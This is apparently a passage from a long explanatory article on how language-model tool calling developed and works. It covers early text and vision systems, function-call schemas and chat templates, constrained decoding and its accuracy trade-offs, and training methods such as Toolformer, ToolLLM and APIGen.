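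This approach fails if the model writes the wrong file name. After a conversation full of names that begin with "image/" and end in ".png", the model is likely to write another name of that form whether or not the file exists. Wu and colleagues evidently encountered this problem, because they wrote in their prompt that Visual ChatGPT "will never fake a file name if not exists". Such an instruction makes invented names less likely but can't rule them out. The harness can catch a name that matches no file, since the lookup fails. It's harder to catch a real name that belongs to the wrong picture, because the tool runs normally and the user gets an edited version of that picture. With HuggingGPT's short labels, the model doesn't have to copy long random strings, but its plan can still refer to the wrong task.

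In October 2023, *ControlLLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem with a "resource hallucination rate", one of several measures of whether a system gives tools the right arguments. The researchers' own system leaves less of this work to the language model. It uses a prepared map of the types of data that each tool accepts and returns, and ordinary software searches the map for a route from the user's files to the desired output. A tool that needs a depth map can therefore appear in a solution only if the user supplied one or an earlier tool produces one. In their overall evaluation of solutions, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 93% for ControlLLM and 59% for the best competing system, though they designed the test themselves.

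Tool descriptions in the prompt also became standard, and they have a similar weakness, since a model can still write the name of a tool that isn't listed. *GRAFT* (2026) used HuggingGPT's method as a baseline and found that it still produced invented tool names. The paper's alternative gives every tool its own token and allows the model to choose only among those tokens, which reduced the rate of invented names to zero. This works because the list of tools is known in advance. Arguments are harder to restrict this way because many of them, such as a search query or the text of an email, have no fixed list of valid values, and models still sometimes make them up.

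## Did tool use begin in computer vision?

In an April 2024 letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng writes that before multimodal models such as LLaVa, GPT-4V and Gemini became widely available, language models "could not process images directly, so a lot of work on tool use" came from the computer vision community. At that time, he adds, calling a function was "the only way" for a system built on a language model to manipulate an image.

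Ng's claim is about how much of the early work vision researchers did. He doesn't say they did all of it or did it first, and in the same letter he notes that developers saw "early on" how much a web search tool would help. But the passage is easy to misremember as a claim that tool use began with images. The published papers support what he wrote about the amount of work, but not the idea that vision came first. The models' inability to see explains the image tools but not tool use in general.

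### Text tools came first

In December 2021, eleven months before VisProg, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and ten commands, including ones to search Bing, follow a link, quote a passage as a reference, and stop to write the answer. The system ignored any other text but counted it towards the limit on actions. After each command, the model got a fresh context with only a summary of its current state. To teach GPT-3 the commands, the researchers trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They also trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. Judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. But people can prefer a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions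 designed around common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true.

A month later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a Google chat model with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The tools were meant to reduce plausible but false statements, which even the largest model still made. LaMDA first drafts a reply. If the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the model's next output begins with "TS", for toolset, followed by a query about his age. The harness sends the query to all three tools, and any tool that can't parse it returns nothing. The search system returns 35, and the model corrects the sentence. LaMDA decides when to send a query and what to put in it, but doesn't choose the tool. In another conversation, its draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who stopped working before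 her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with a remark about her Japanese flower arranging. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, far below the figure for people using the same tools.

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, describes a neural network called a router that sends each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, or to a general language model if no module fits. The router in MRKL (pronounced "miracle") also has to extract the arguments, which can be difficult. For example, it must connect "I lost one ball" with subtraction. The researchers trained their system on sums with single-digit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. It scored 100% on addition at every length, while GPT-3 without a calculator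 fell from 100% at two digits to 25.5% at four and 9.3% at five. Because the calculator does the arithmetic, only a wrong operation or number can cause an error, but such errors were common when the wording changed. After training on numerals alone, the system got 15.6% of problems right when the numbers were spelled out. Training on spelled-out numbers raised this to 98.8%.

*TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), published by Google researchers later that month, looks most like present-day tool calling. The model writes the tool's name and input as part of its text. When a user asks how hot it will get in New York, the model writes a weather lookup with the region set to NYC, then a marker that requests the result. The harness detects the marker, runs the lookup and appends the forecast, and the model continues with the day's high. To teach the model to search, the researchers started with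 150 demonstrations, had it practise on questions with known answers, and retrained it on the attempts that came out right. On factual questions, a model of 220 million parameters with search beat one of 3 billion parameters without it. But the test made searching easy, because the index held only Wikipedia passages already known to contain answers to questions in the dataset.

None of these systems was the first. Parisi and colleagues cite work from 2019 that gave a calculator to BERT, an earlier Google language model. Thoppilan and colleagues compare their method with an earlier system for booking cinema tickets, in which a trained model called outside services. The starting date depends on how much a system must do to count as using tools, but these early examples all work with text.

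Neural module networks, which date from 2015, are the best candidate for an earlier start in vision, but a parser arranged their modules, and no language model wrote a request. Andreas and colleagues took part of the idea from research on text, in which other groups had used parsers to turn questions into logical expressions that software then evaluated against stored facts. The survey *Visual question answering* makes the same connection. Anyone who counts module networks as tool use should probably count those text systems too, which would mean that tool use began with text.

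*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, April 2022), a Google project, is stronger evidence that tool use began in computer vision. It came a month before MRKL and TALM, and connected language, vision and audio models by having them exchange text. To caption a photograph, a vision model picks likely places and objects from long lists, a script inserts them into a prompt, GPT-3 writes several captions, and the vision model chooses the one that fits best. The script fixes the order of these steps, so GPT-3 doesn't request any of them.

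Two of the project's demonstrations come closer to tool use. In a cooking assistant, the language model is prompted to write "(image)" when something is easier to show than describe. When the user asks how big a medium bowl is, the model writes "(image)" and a description, and the harness searches a recipe video for a matching frame. The frame is for the user, since the language model can't see it. In the other demonstration, a language model plans the movements of a simulated robot arm and can write each step as code such as `robot.pick_and_place("red block", "blue block")`. This is recognisably a function call, but the demonstration came four months after WebGPT.

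Text remained the usual medium for tools into 2023. *Toolformer* (2023) describes a model trained to use five tools, whose inputs and outputs all had to be expressible as text. The table lists these systems in order, along with the vision systems and two OpenAI products that made tool calling widely available.

| Date | System | What it called | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | Neural module networks | Small vision networks trained together | Images |
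| Dec 2021 | WebGPT | A text browser with Bing search | Text |
| Jan 2022 | LaMDA's toolset | Search, calculator, translator | Text |
| Apr 2022 | Socratic Models | Vision and audio models, web search, robot controls | Images, sound, text |
| May 2022 | MRKL | Calculator, currency converter, databases, other language models | Text |
| May 2022 | TALM | Search, formula solver | Text |
| Oct 2022 | ReAct | Wikipedia, text games | Text |
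| Nov 2022 | PAL (program-aided language models) | Python interpreter | Text |
| Nov 2022 | VisProg | Vision models, image-editing routines, GPT-3 | Images |
| Feb 2023 | *Toolformer* | Question answering, Wikipedia search, calculator, calendar, translator | Text |
| Mar 2023 | Visual ChatGPT | 22 vision models | Images |
| Mar 2023 | ViperGPT | Vision models, GPT-3, Python | Images |
| Mar 2023 | MM-REACT | Microsoft's vision services, Bing, a mathematics tool | Images |
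| Mar 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Other companies' online services | Text |
| Mar 2023 | HuggingGPT | Models published on Hugging Face | Images, sound, video, text |
| Jun 2023 | OpenAI function calling | Any function a developer describes | Text |

### How much of the early work was about images

The table lists 13 research systems, leaving out the two products and the module networks. Six of them work largely with images, if HuggingGPT counts. Only two of those six, Socratic Models and VisProg, appeared before March 2023, compared with seven text systems. The other four then came out within a month. The table is a selection of well-known work, so these proportions are only a rough guide, but they easily fit Ng's "a lot" and don't support "most".

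By the time of that rush, there was enough research on tool use for a survey, and *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, February 2023) reviewed language models with reasoning skills and tools. Hu and colleagues (2026) also begin their history mainly with text systems, including WebGPT, LaMDA, MRKL and TALM. They present ViperGPT as a later extension of work like PAL, in which a model writes code to do its calculations. ViperGPT did come after PAL, but VisProg came out in the same month as PAL, so vision researchers weren't simply adapting a finished method when they had a language model write programs.

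### Why vision researchers turned to tools

Vision researchers had an unusually large supply of specialised models that a language model could call. Yang and colleagues point out that different vision problems usually need different models, and that people often had to select and combine them by hand. To find out who is in a picture, for example, someone might run a tagging model to check for people, then run a celebrity-recognition model if it found any. A language model could choose the models instead, provided that it could request each one in text. It still needed the specialised models because it couldn't see the picture itself.

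Many questions about pictures, like the muffin question, can be broken into steps, and module networks had used a separate module for each step years earlier. Andreas and colleagues suggested that users could bypass the parser and combine the trained modules themselves by writing a query such as `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))`. In VisProg, GPT-3 translates the user's request into a program of this kind.

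This helps explain why vision researchers found tool use attractive, but some of them learned the method from text research. Yang and colleagues write that MM-REACT "is motivated by REACT", which they describe as calling natural language processing tools such as search engines and calculators. They built their system with LangChain, existing software for connecting language models to tools. At the end of his letter, Ng recommends their paper, which traces its method to text research.

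The timing also suggests that language models' inability to process images was not enough by itself to bring about image tools. GPT-3 couldn't process images in 2020, but most of the image systems in the table appeared almost three years later. In April 2022, Zeng and colleagues still relied mainly on scripts to decide which model ran next. Yang and colleagues say that ChatGPT's skill at following instructions encouraged them to let it choose the tools. Image tools had been desirable all along because language models couldn't process images, and better language models and ReAct's published example probably made them practical.

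Text researchers had other reasons to use tools. Karpas and colleagues wanted current information, reliable arithmetic, and access to private information, such as a company's list of clients. A model with perfect vision would still need tools for all three. Ng himself reports that tool use has "exploded" since multimodal models arrived, which would be odd if models had needed tools mainly because they couldn't process images.

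### Other ways to handle an image

Ng's phrase "the only way" is wrong if taken literally. Flamingo took images directly in April 2022, as did BLIP-2 and PaLM-E in early 2023. Yang and colleagues explain that in such models, a vision module converts the picture into tokens or lists of numbers that the language model can process along with the words. ViperGPT's designers clearly knew of this approach, since they used BLIP-2 as one of their tools.

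Ng's reference to "widespread availability" is a better defence of the phrase than reading "manipulate" as "edit", since a method can exist for years before most developers can use it. The "edit" reading does help, because PaLM-E produces text. It can describe a photograph but can't return one with the sky replaced, so a system built on it would still need to call an image editor. But Ng's own example is object recognition, which doesn't change the picture.

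Cost was one reason Visual ChatGPT's designers avoided training a new model. Zeng and colleagues write that adjusting a language model with more than 100 billion parameters can be prohibitively expensive and may make it worse at other tasks. Their own demonstrations required no training, but captioning 100 test images still cost about $150 in GPT-3 fees.

Where plenty of training data existed, avoiding training also produced much worse results. Zeng and colleagues compared Socratic Models with ClipCap, a system trained on captioned pictures, at captioning ordinary photographs. On CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match those written by people, ClipCap scored 152.4 and Socratic Models 44.5, or 76.3 with three example captions in the prompt. At captioning pictures in articles, Socratic Models scored 38.9 against 11.3 for a system trained on 77,534 images. But the language model did about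 as well when it received the article without the picture, so this result is weak evidence of how well the combined system handled images. Connecting existing models made more sense for tasks with little data, or for a group that couldn't pay for the training.

It also let researchers improve a system by replacing one part. When Yang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with a text-only version of GPT-4, MM-REACT correctly answered a physics question it had previously got wrong. They didn't have to retrain any of the vision models.

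The other obstacle was that Yang and colleagues could reach ChatGPT only through an online service that accepted only text, so they couldn't attach a vision module to it as Flamingo's developers had done with their own language model. OpenAI had already shown a version of GPT-4 that took images, but Yang and colleagues had to rely on the company's published demonstration for their comparison. In March 2023, researchers outside OpenAI therefore needed another program to analyze a photograph before ChatGPT could answer questions about it.

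## How a function call is written and parsed

The chat systems of March 2023 found calls by searching the model's reply for a pattern and missed any call that the model worded differently. That June, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to write calls. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes training them to detect when a user's message requires a function and to reply with arguments that fit the developer's description of that function. Given a function named `send_email`, for example, the model could turn a request to invite Anya for coffee into a call with a recipient and a message.

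The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the same day that this was effectively ReAct's pattern. The cycle of call and result hadn't changed, but developers no longer had to include worked examples of the format in every prompt.

### One call, token by token

A developer who wants a model to look up the weather first writes a schema. This one follows the format in OpenAI's current guide:

```json
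{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Looks up the weather in a place right now.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "A city with its country"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
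  }
}
```

The `location` argument can be any text, while `enum` limits `units` to the two listed values. `required` makes both arguments mandatory, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out any others. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes nearly the same format, with the arguments under `input_schema`.

The model reads only a sequence of tokens, so a set of rules called the chat template merges the schemas, the standing instructions and the conversation into one text. Anthropic's template opens with a statement that tools are available, followed by formatting instructions, the schemas and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's template writes the schemas in a syntax that its models learned during training. Each company has its own syntax, but Lambert notes that chat templates hide the differences from developers.

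The template also marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Many models do this with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. If a user types the characters of such a token into a message, well-designed software converts them into ordinary tokens, so they can't mark the start of a new message.

Suppose the user asks about the weather in Paris. The sequence now ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. The next token might be an ordinary word, the beginning of a reply in plain English, or it might be a marker that opens a tool call. The model gives each possibility a probability, as it does for any other token, and the decision to use a tool comes down to which one the software picks. After the opening marker, the model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, in fragments such as `{"` and `location`, until it has produced this:

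`{"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}`

A closing marker ends the call, and the software stops the model there. Otherwise, the model could keep predicting text, and after a weather request that text would likely be a made-up weather report. In an older format, described in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, developers had to arrange the stop themselves by supplying the closing tag as a stop sequence, a string that halts the model when it appears. They then put the function's result between another pair of tags.

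The provider's software now does this work and passes the call to the developer's application as a record containing the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The application runs its own weather code and sends back a result, such as `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`, labelled with the same identifier, along with the earlier context. With OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they reply, the application must return that reasoning too. The template converts everything into tokens again, and the model continues with a sentence saying that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

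OpenAI gives tool results their own message type, while Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to send them in a message with the role "user", which is also used for what the person typed. Anthropic's service rejects the message if other text comes before the result. Both companies accept images and documents as results, so a tool can now return a picture itself instead of a file name.

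### Several calls, forced calls and failed calls

If the user asks for the weather in Paris and Bogotá and an email to Bob, the model can write three calls in one turn. The two weather calls have the same name, and their results may come back in either order, so the identifiers are needed to match each temperature to its city. Writing the calls together saves round trips, but it only works when no call depends on another's result. Developers can limit the model to one call at a time with OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` setting or the `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting described in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

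Another setting, `tool_choice`, controls whether the model can or must call a tool. By default, the model decides. A developer can instead forbid calls, require a call to a particular tool, or require a call but let the model choose the tool. OpenAI also lets the developer restrict the model to some of the tools without removing the other schemas from the context. This keeps the beginning of the context the same across requests, so the service can reuse its earlier processing and charge the customer less.

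Anthropic forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's turn. The model then continues from inside a tool call, so it can't first explain what it is doing, even if the user has asked it to. In mid-2026 Anthropic did not allow forced calls together with extended thinking, its mode for reasoning before a reply, and one model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not support forced calls. Forcing a call also prevents the model from replying without a tool when that would be sensible. If the user has only said hello, a model that must call `get_weather` has to supply a city that nobody mentioned.

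A call can fail because the tool breaks or because the call itself is faulty. In both cases the application can return the error message as the result. Anthropic's format has a field named `is_error` for such results, and an example in Anthropic's guide returns "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter". The message goes into the context, so the model can read what was wrong and write a corrected call. According to Anthropic, Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user. During development, the guide recommends writing a more detailed description of the tool, since a missing argument usually means that the model didn't have enough information.

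### Blocking tokens that break the schema

The trained models of 2023 still often got the format wrong. Late that year OpenAI added a "JSON mode", which made valid JSON more likely but did not ensure that it contained the right fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives results from the company's own test of complex schemas. The GPT-4 model of June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A GPT-4o model released in August 2024, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%, and 100% with constrained decoding.

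The last seven percentage points matter because agents make many calls. If each call has a 93% chance of fitting its schema and failures are independent, the chance that ten calls all fit is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. Anthropic introduced its own guarantee in November 2025, and *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) records its general release in February 2026.

Constrained decoding changes how the software picks each token and leaves the model's weights alone. Before each choice, the software works out the set *A* of tokens that could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. If the model gave token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), the new probability of an allowed token is

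*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *A*.

The set *A* changes after every token. OpenAI illustrates this with a schema for an object that has one field, a number named `value`. At the start, the allowed tokens include `{` and `{"`. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace would break the format, so the software blocks it. The next characters have to complete `value`.

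One way to keep track of this is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a list of what may follow each one. It works well for flat schemas such as the one for the weather tool. It fails when objects can contain other objects to any depth, because the software must track how many brackets are still open, and a fixed number of states can track only a limited number. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which a rule can refer to itself. A rule for a part of a web page, for instance, can allow it to contain further parts of the same kind.

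Converting a schema into a grammar delays the first request that uses it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the delay was up to 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, after which the service stored the result for reuse. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a limit of 180 seconds for the conversion. It also lists limits of 20 strict tools and 24 optional arguments per request, the latter because each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar. Schemas that refer to themselves aren't accepted.

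#### A valid call with the wrong unit

Suppose a student asks for the temperature in Paris in kelvin. The model has written the call up to the value of `units`, and for simplicity each unit is a single token. The schema allows only celsius and fahrenheit, whose probabilities add up to 0.45, so the software divides each by 0.45.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.45 | 0 |
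| celsius | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| fahrenheit | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0 |

The call will be valid whichever unit the software picks, but wrong either way because the student wanted kelvin. Without the constraint, the model would quite likely have written "kelvin", and the application would have rejected the call with an error listing the permitted units. The model could then have asked for celsius and added 273.15. With the constraint, it can still do that conversion if it notices the unit in the result, but no error message prompts it to.

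The blocking also works one token at a time, without checking whether an allowed token can lead to a sensible answer. For example, a schema might list only the cities "New York" and "Delhi" when a user asks about New Delhi. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Delhi" 0.1, and the schema allows both. After "New", the model would almost always continue with "Delhi" and gives "York" a probability of only 0.01, but the schema permits only "York", so the tool receives "New York" 90% of the time. If the software compared complete answers instead, "New York" would have a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Delhi" would have 0.1, so it would choose "Delhi" about 92% of the time. In practice the model can read the permitted values in its context, which should make such severe mismatches rare.

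#### Limits of the guarantee

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives a flight-booking tool as an example. Without strict mode, the model might give the number of passengers as text, such as "two" or "2". With strict mode, the schema ensures a whole number but not the right one, so the guide slightly overstates the guarantee when it says the call will always contain the number 2. The schema can't even rule out 500 passengers unless the developer lists each acceptable number, because Anthropic's grammars don't enforce minimum and maximum values.

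The output may not match the required form if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes changes the capitalisation of a listed value, writing "Topic" for "topic", and that this produces no error.

OpenAI did not make strict mode the default in 2024, partly because it delayed the first request. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, gave another reason: failures become "rarer but more catastrophic", because a badly confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. OpenAI's newer interface tries by default to convert a developer's schema to strict mode and falls back to ordinary calling if it can't.

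### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

A stricter format could also make the model worse at choosing tools. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) argue that a model has to divide its effort between getting the syntax right and picking the right tool. They cite an experiment by Tam and colleagues (2024) in which requiring JSON lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 27.3 percentage points. Because answering a maths problem is a different task from writing a tool call, they also ran their own comparison.

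The alternative method gives the model a list of tools in plain English. The model first writes down its thoughts about which are relevant, then repeats the name of every tool with YES or NO beside it. Ordinary software picks out the tools marked YES and runs them, and a separate step writes the reply to the user. For comparison, each model also used its built-in tool calling with the same tool descriptions.

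The researchers tested ten models on two imaginary assistants. One assistant had seven tools and served customers of a music venue, and the other had eight and offered mental health support. The researchers wrote 16 messages for each assistant and decided in advance which tools each message required. A model passed only if it chose exactly those tools. They ran every message under each method five times with the original prompt and five times with a reworded one, for a total of 640 trials per model and 6,400 in all.

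Every model was more accurate with plain English than with built-in calling, with average accuracy of 87.5% compared with 69.1%. The gain was larger for models whose weights are public, from 58.7% to 84.8%, than for closed models, from 79.6% to 90.2%. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%. Rewording the prompts reduced the average gain from 21.2 to 15.4 points.

The 6,400 trials used only 32 different messages, so the result is less impressive than the number of trials makes it seem. The average also depends heavily on two models. Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while the other eight gained about 12 points on average. Kimi K2's 50-point jump may mean that the service hosting it mishandled its built-in calls, in which case JSON itself wasn't at fault.

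The two methods differed in several ways at once. The plain-English prompt asked the model to think before choosing, made it consider every tool by name, and left the reply to a separate step. Johnson and colleagues list the last two as possible causes of the gain, along with the shorter input, which averaged 563 tokens instead of 1,070. Any of these differences might account for much of the gain. None of the tools took arguments, so the test leaves out the part of a call where a schema is most useful. A model can mark a weather tool YES, but it still has to supply the city in a form the software can read.

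*Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much thinking before a call might matter. It compares three ways of prompting a model: to write the call straight away, to think step by step in its own way first, or to follow a template of seven steps. The steps include deciding whether any function is relevant, extracting the arguments from the user's request, converting them to the right type, and checking a draft of the call. The model had to produce a structured call in all three conditions.

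On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls, GPT-4o scored 78.5% when it wrote the call at once, 78.7% when it first reasoned in free form, and 80.8% when it reasoned with the template. On a second test, Nexus, it scored 45.4% without reasoning and 51.5% with the template. Adding structure to the reasoning therefore helped GPT-4o a little, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that structure harms accuracy.

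The template did not help every model. On the Berkeley test, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 77.3% when it wrote the call directly, 62.3% with free-form thinking and 73.3% with the template. A small model, Mistral-7B, fell from 57.6% to 46.9% with the template. Dang and colleagues attribute that drop to trouble following the steps and the format. After they trained the model on examples that used the template, it scored 71.4%. This fits what Johnson and colleagues suggest, that public models gained more from plain English because they had been trained less on structured calls. If that's right, the accuracy lost by using a format depends mostly on how familiar the model is with it, and the loss should shrink as training improves.

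Neither experiment isolates the effect of constrained decoding. Researchers would have to run the same model on the same prompt with and without token blocking, and score whether the tool and its arguments were what the user wanted. OpenAI's rise from 93% to 100% comes close, but it measured only whether the output fitted the schema. So far there is decent evidence that some models choose tools better when they can think and answer in plain English, but little evidence about how much of the difference is due to constrained decoding.

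Developers can keep the strict format and still let the model reason before it answers. OpenAI suggests adding a text field for reasoning to the schema, ahead of the answer field, because the model writes from left to right and reasoning that comes after the answer can't influence it. Anthropic's service always puts required fields first, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

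JSON is also awkward when the argument is a long piece of text, such as a computer program, because every quotation mark and line break inside it needs a special code. OpenAI's "custom tools" avoid this problem by accepting plain text, which suits models that write code instead of individual calls. A developer can still restrict that text with a grammar, for example to require a date and time in a fixed order. OpenAI advises keeping these grammars simple, because a complicated one can cause the model to write long, repetitive text that follows the grammar but has the wrong meaning.

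## How models learn when and how to call tools

Constrained decoding can force a call into the right form, but it doesn't determine whether the call is worth making. Models learn to judge that mostly through training. Researchers have let a model add calls to ordinary text and kept the helpful ones for training, trained it to copy correct calls, and had it attempt whole tasks so that training could reinforce successful attempts.

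### Toolformer

WebGPT learned its commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. *Toolformer*, a Meta project from February 2023, needed only a handful of examples for each tool because its model, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J, produced the rest of the training data.

For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt containing a few example sentences with calls inserted in sensible places. They gave GPT-J this prompt followed by a passage from the web, and calculated how likely it was to start a call at each position in the passage. For most tools, they kept up to five positions where the probability was above 5%, had GPT-J write up to five calls at each, and ran them all.

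One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Just before "29%", the model can propose `Calculator(400 / 1400)`, which returns 0.29. The passage already contains the words that come next, so the software can measure whether the result makes them easier to predict, and nobody has to judge whether the call is useful.

The measure is a weighted prediction loss. For a call at position *i*, it is

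*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ₖ log *p*(*x*ᵢ₊ₖ | *z*, all earlier tokens), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here *x*ᵢ₊ₖ is the token *k* places after position *i*, and *z* is any text that the software puts in front of the passage. The loss is large when the model gives the actual tokens a low probability. The weights *w*ₖ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens and zero after that, which favours calls placed just before their result is needed.

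The software calculates this loss with nothing in front of the passage, with only the call in front, and with both the call and its result. *L*⁺ is the loss with the result, and *L*⁻ is the smaller of the other two. The call stays in the training data if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where the threshold *τ* is 1.0 for most tools. It is 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few examples. The comparison includes the call without its result because a well-chosen question can be a hint in itself. The expression 400 / 1400 suggests that a number is coming, and the tool shouldn't get credit for that.

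Suppose GPT-J gives the token "29" the probabilities below, and each of the next four tokens has the same probability in all three cases, so they cancel out.

| Text in front of the passage | Probability of "29" | Weighted loss from "29" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| The call | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| The call and its result | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The difference is 1.07 − 0.17 = 0.90, so the call passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5. It would have failed the threshold of 1.0 used for most other tools.

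The software inserts the remaining calls and their results into the original passages, and the researchers train GPT-J further on the combined text. The final data has 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 3,680 with calculator calls.

The filter removed some useless calls, such as one where GPT-J divided 85 by 23 in a passage that began "85 patients (23%)". The result of that call slightly raised the loss. But the loss is only a rough guide to usefulness. The phrase "Catch this fast train to success!" led to a search that returned chart positions for a song called "Fast Train". Those results reduced the loss by 0.92, while a helpful translation of a Portuguese page title reduced it by only 0.70.

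Toolformer did well when a single lookup or calculation was enough. On T-REx, a set of statements that each have a missing fact, it scored 53.5%, compared with 34.9% when the researchers disabled its calls and 39.8% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% with calls disabled and 14.0% for GPT-3. GPT-3 did better on trivia questions, scoring 65.9% to Toolformer's 48.8%. The researchers attributed this to their simple search engine and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed query. When they repeated the training on smaller models, those with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from most tools.

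Toolformer generated the calls for each tool separately, so its training data never showed one tool's output going into another. A question about which team a footballer plays for now might require checking the date and then searching, but Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of such questions. The method was also inefficient, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It suits only tools that fetch or calculate something. Sending an email doesn't make the next sentence of a web page easier to predict, so this filter would discard the call.

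### Copying correct calls

Supervised training gives the model a request, the available tools and a correct response, and adjusts the model to make that response more likely. This works for any kind of tool, but someone has to supply the correct responses. Most researchers have used a stronger language model to write them.

For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace of online services, and kept 16,464 after removing those that were broken or unreliable. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, but the researchers use the word for a single type of request. Their software picked a few related APIs at a time and asked ChatGPT to invent user requests that would need them, with three human-written examples as a guide. It then removed any user request for which ChatGPT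 had listed an API outside the selection, leaving almost 200,000.

ChatGPT next had to fulfil each request by calling the real services. Following ReAct's pattern, it succeeded on only 35.3% of a test sample, often because one bad call led to a string of others. Qin and colleagues therefore let it go back to an earlier point and try something different. This raised the success rate to 63.8%, compared with 44.5% when ReAct was restarted until it had cost the same amount. They then trained LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on only the 126,486 successful sequences.

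The trained model, ToolLLaMA, completed 66.7% of test requests, close to ChatGPT's 64.8% and below GPT-4's 71.1%. Two other open models trained for general conversation completed none. But these three scores depend on letting the models go back and try again. With ReAct alone, ToolLLaMA completed 29.0% and ChatGPT 40.2%, so the smaller model had not really matched its teacher. ChatGPT also judged which attempts had succeeded.

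A successful sequence can still contain a poor call. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, a Salesforce project, checked each example more strictly. A language model wrote a request together with the calls that should answer it, and the example then had to pass three checks:

- Ordinary software confirmed that the call was readable and used only functions and arguments that existed.
- The software ran the call and rejected it if it produced an error.
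- Another language model read the request, the call and the result, and judged whether the result answered the request.

The last check was needed because a faulty call can run without an error. If a user asks about the weather in two cities and the call covers only one, the service returns a correct forecast for that city.

The share of examples that passed the checks depended on the model that wrote them. Of 40,000 examples by DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 817 failed the format check, 3,359 failed when run and 2,165 failed the check on meaning, which left 84%. Only 34% of those by the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed, and 15,496 failed when run. Adding rejected examples back to the training data made both trained models worse, especially the smaller one. This is good evidence that the checks removed harmful examples and not just untidy ones.

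A model of 7 billion parameters trained on about 60,000 checked examples scored 85.65% on the Berkeley leaderboard in June 2024, ranking sixth, ahead of GPT-4o at 82.94%. The model it was built from had scored about 40%. The examples covered only single requests, with no conversation and no call that depended on an earlier result. ToolACE went further by generating dialogues between several simulated participants and putting them through two layers of verification, according to *HyFunc* (2026).

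A tool call is the right response in nearly every example in these collections, because the researchers chose the tools first and had a model invent requests to suit them. A model trained only on such data learns little about when not to call a tool.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

In supervised training, the model learns from somebody else's successful attempts, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason research has turned towards reinforcement learning since 2024.

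A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and software gives each one a score, called its reward. An attempt's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r* is the attempt's own reward.

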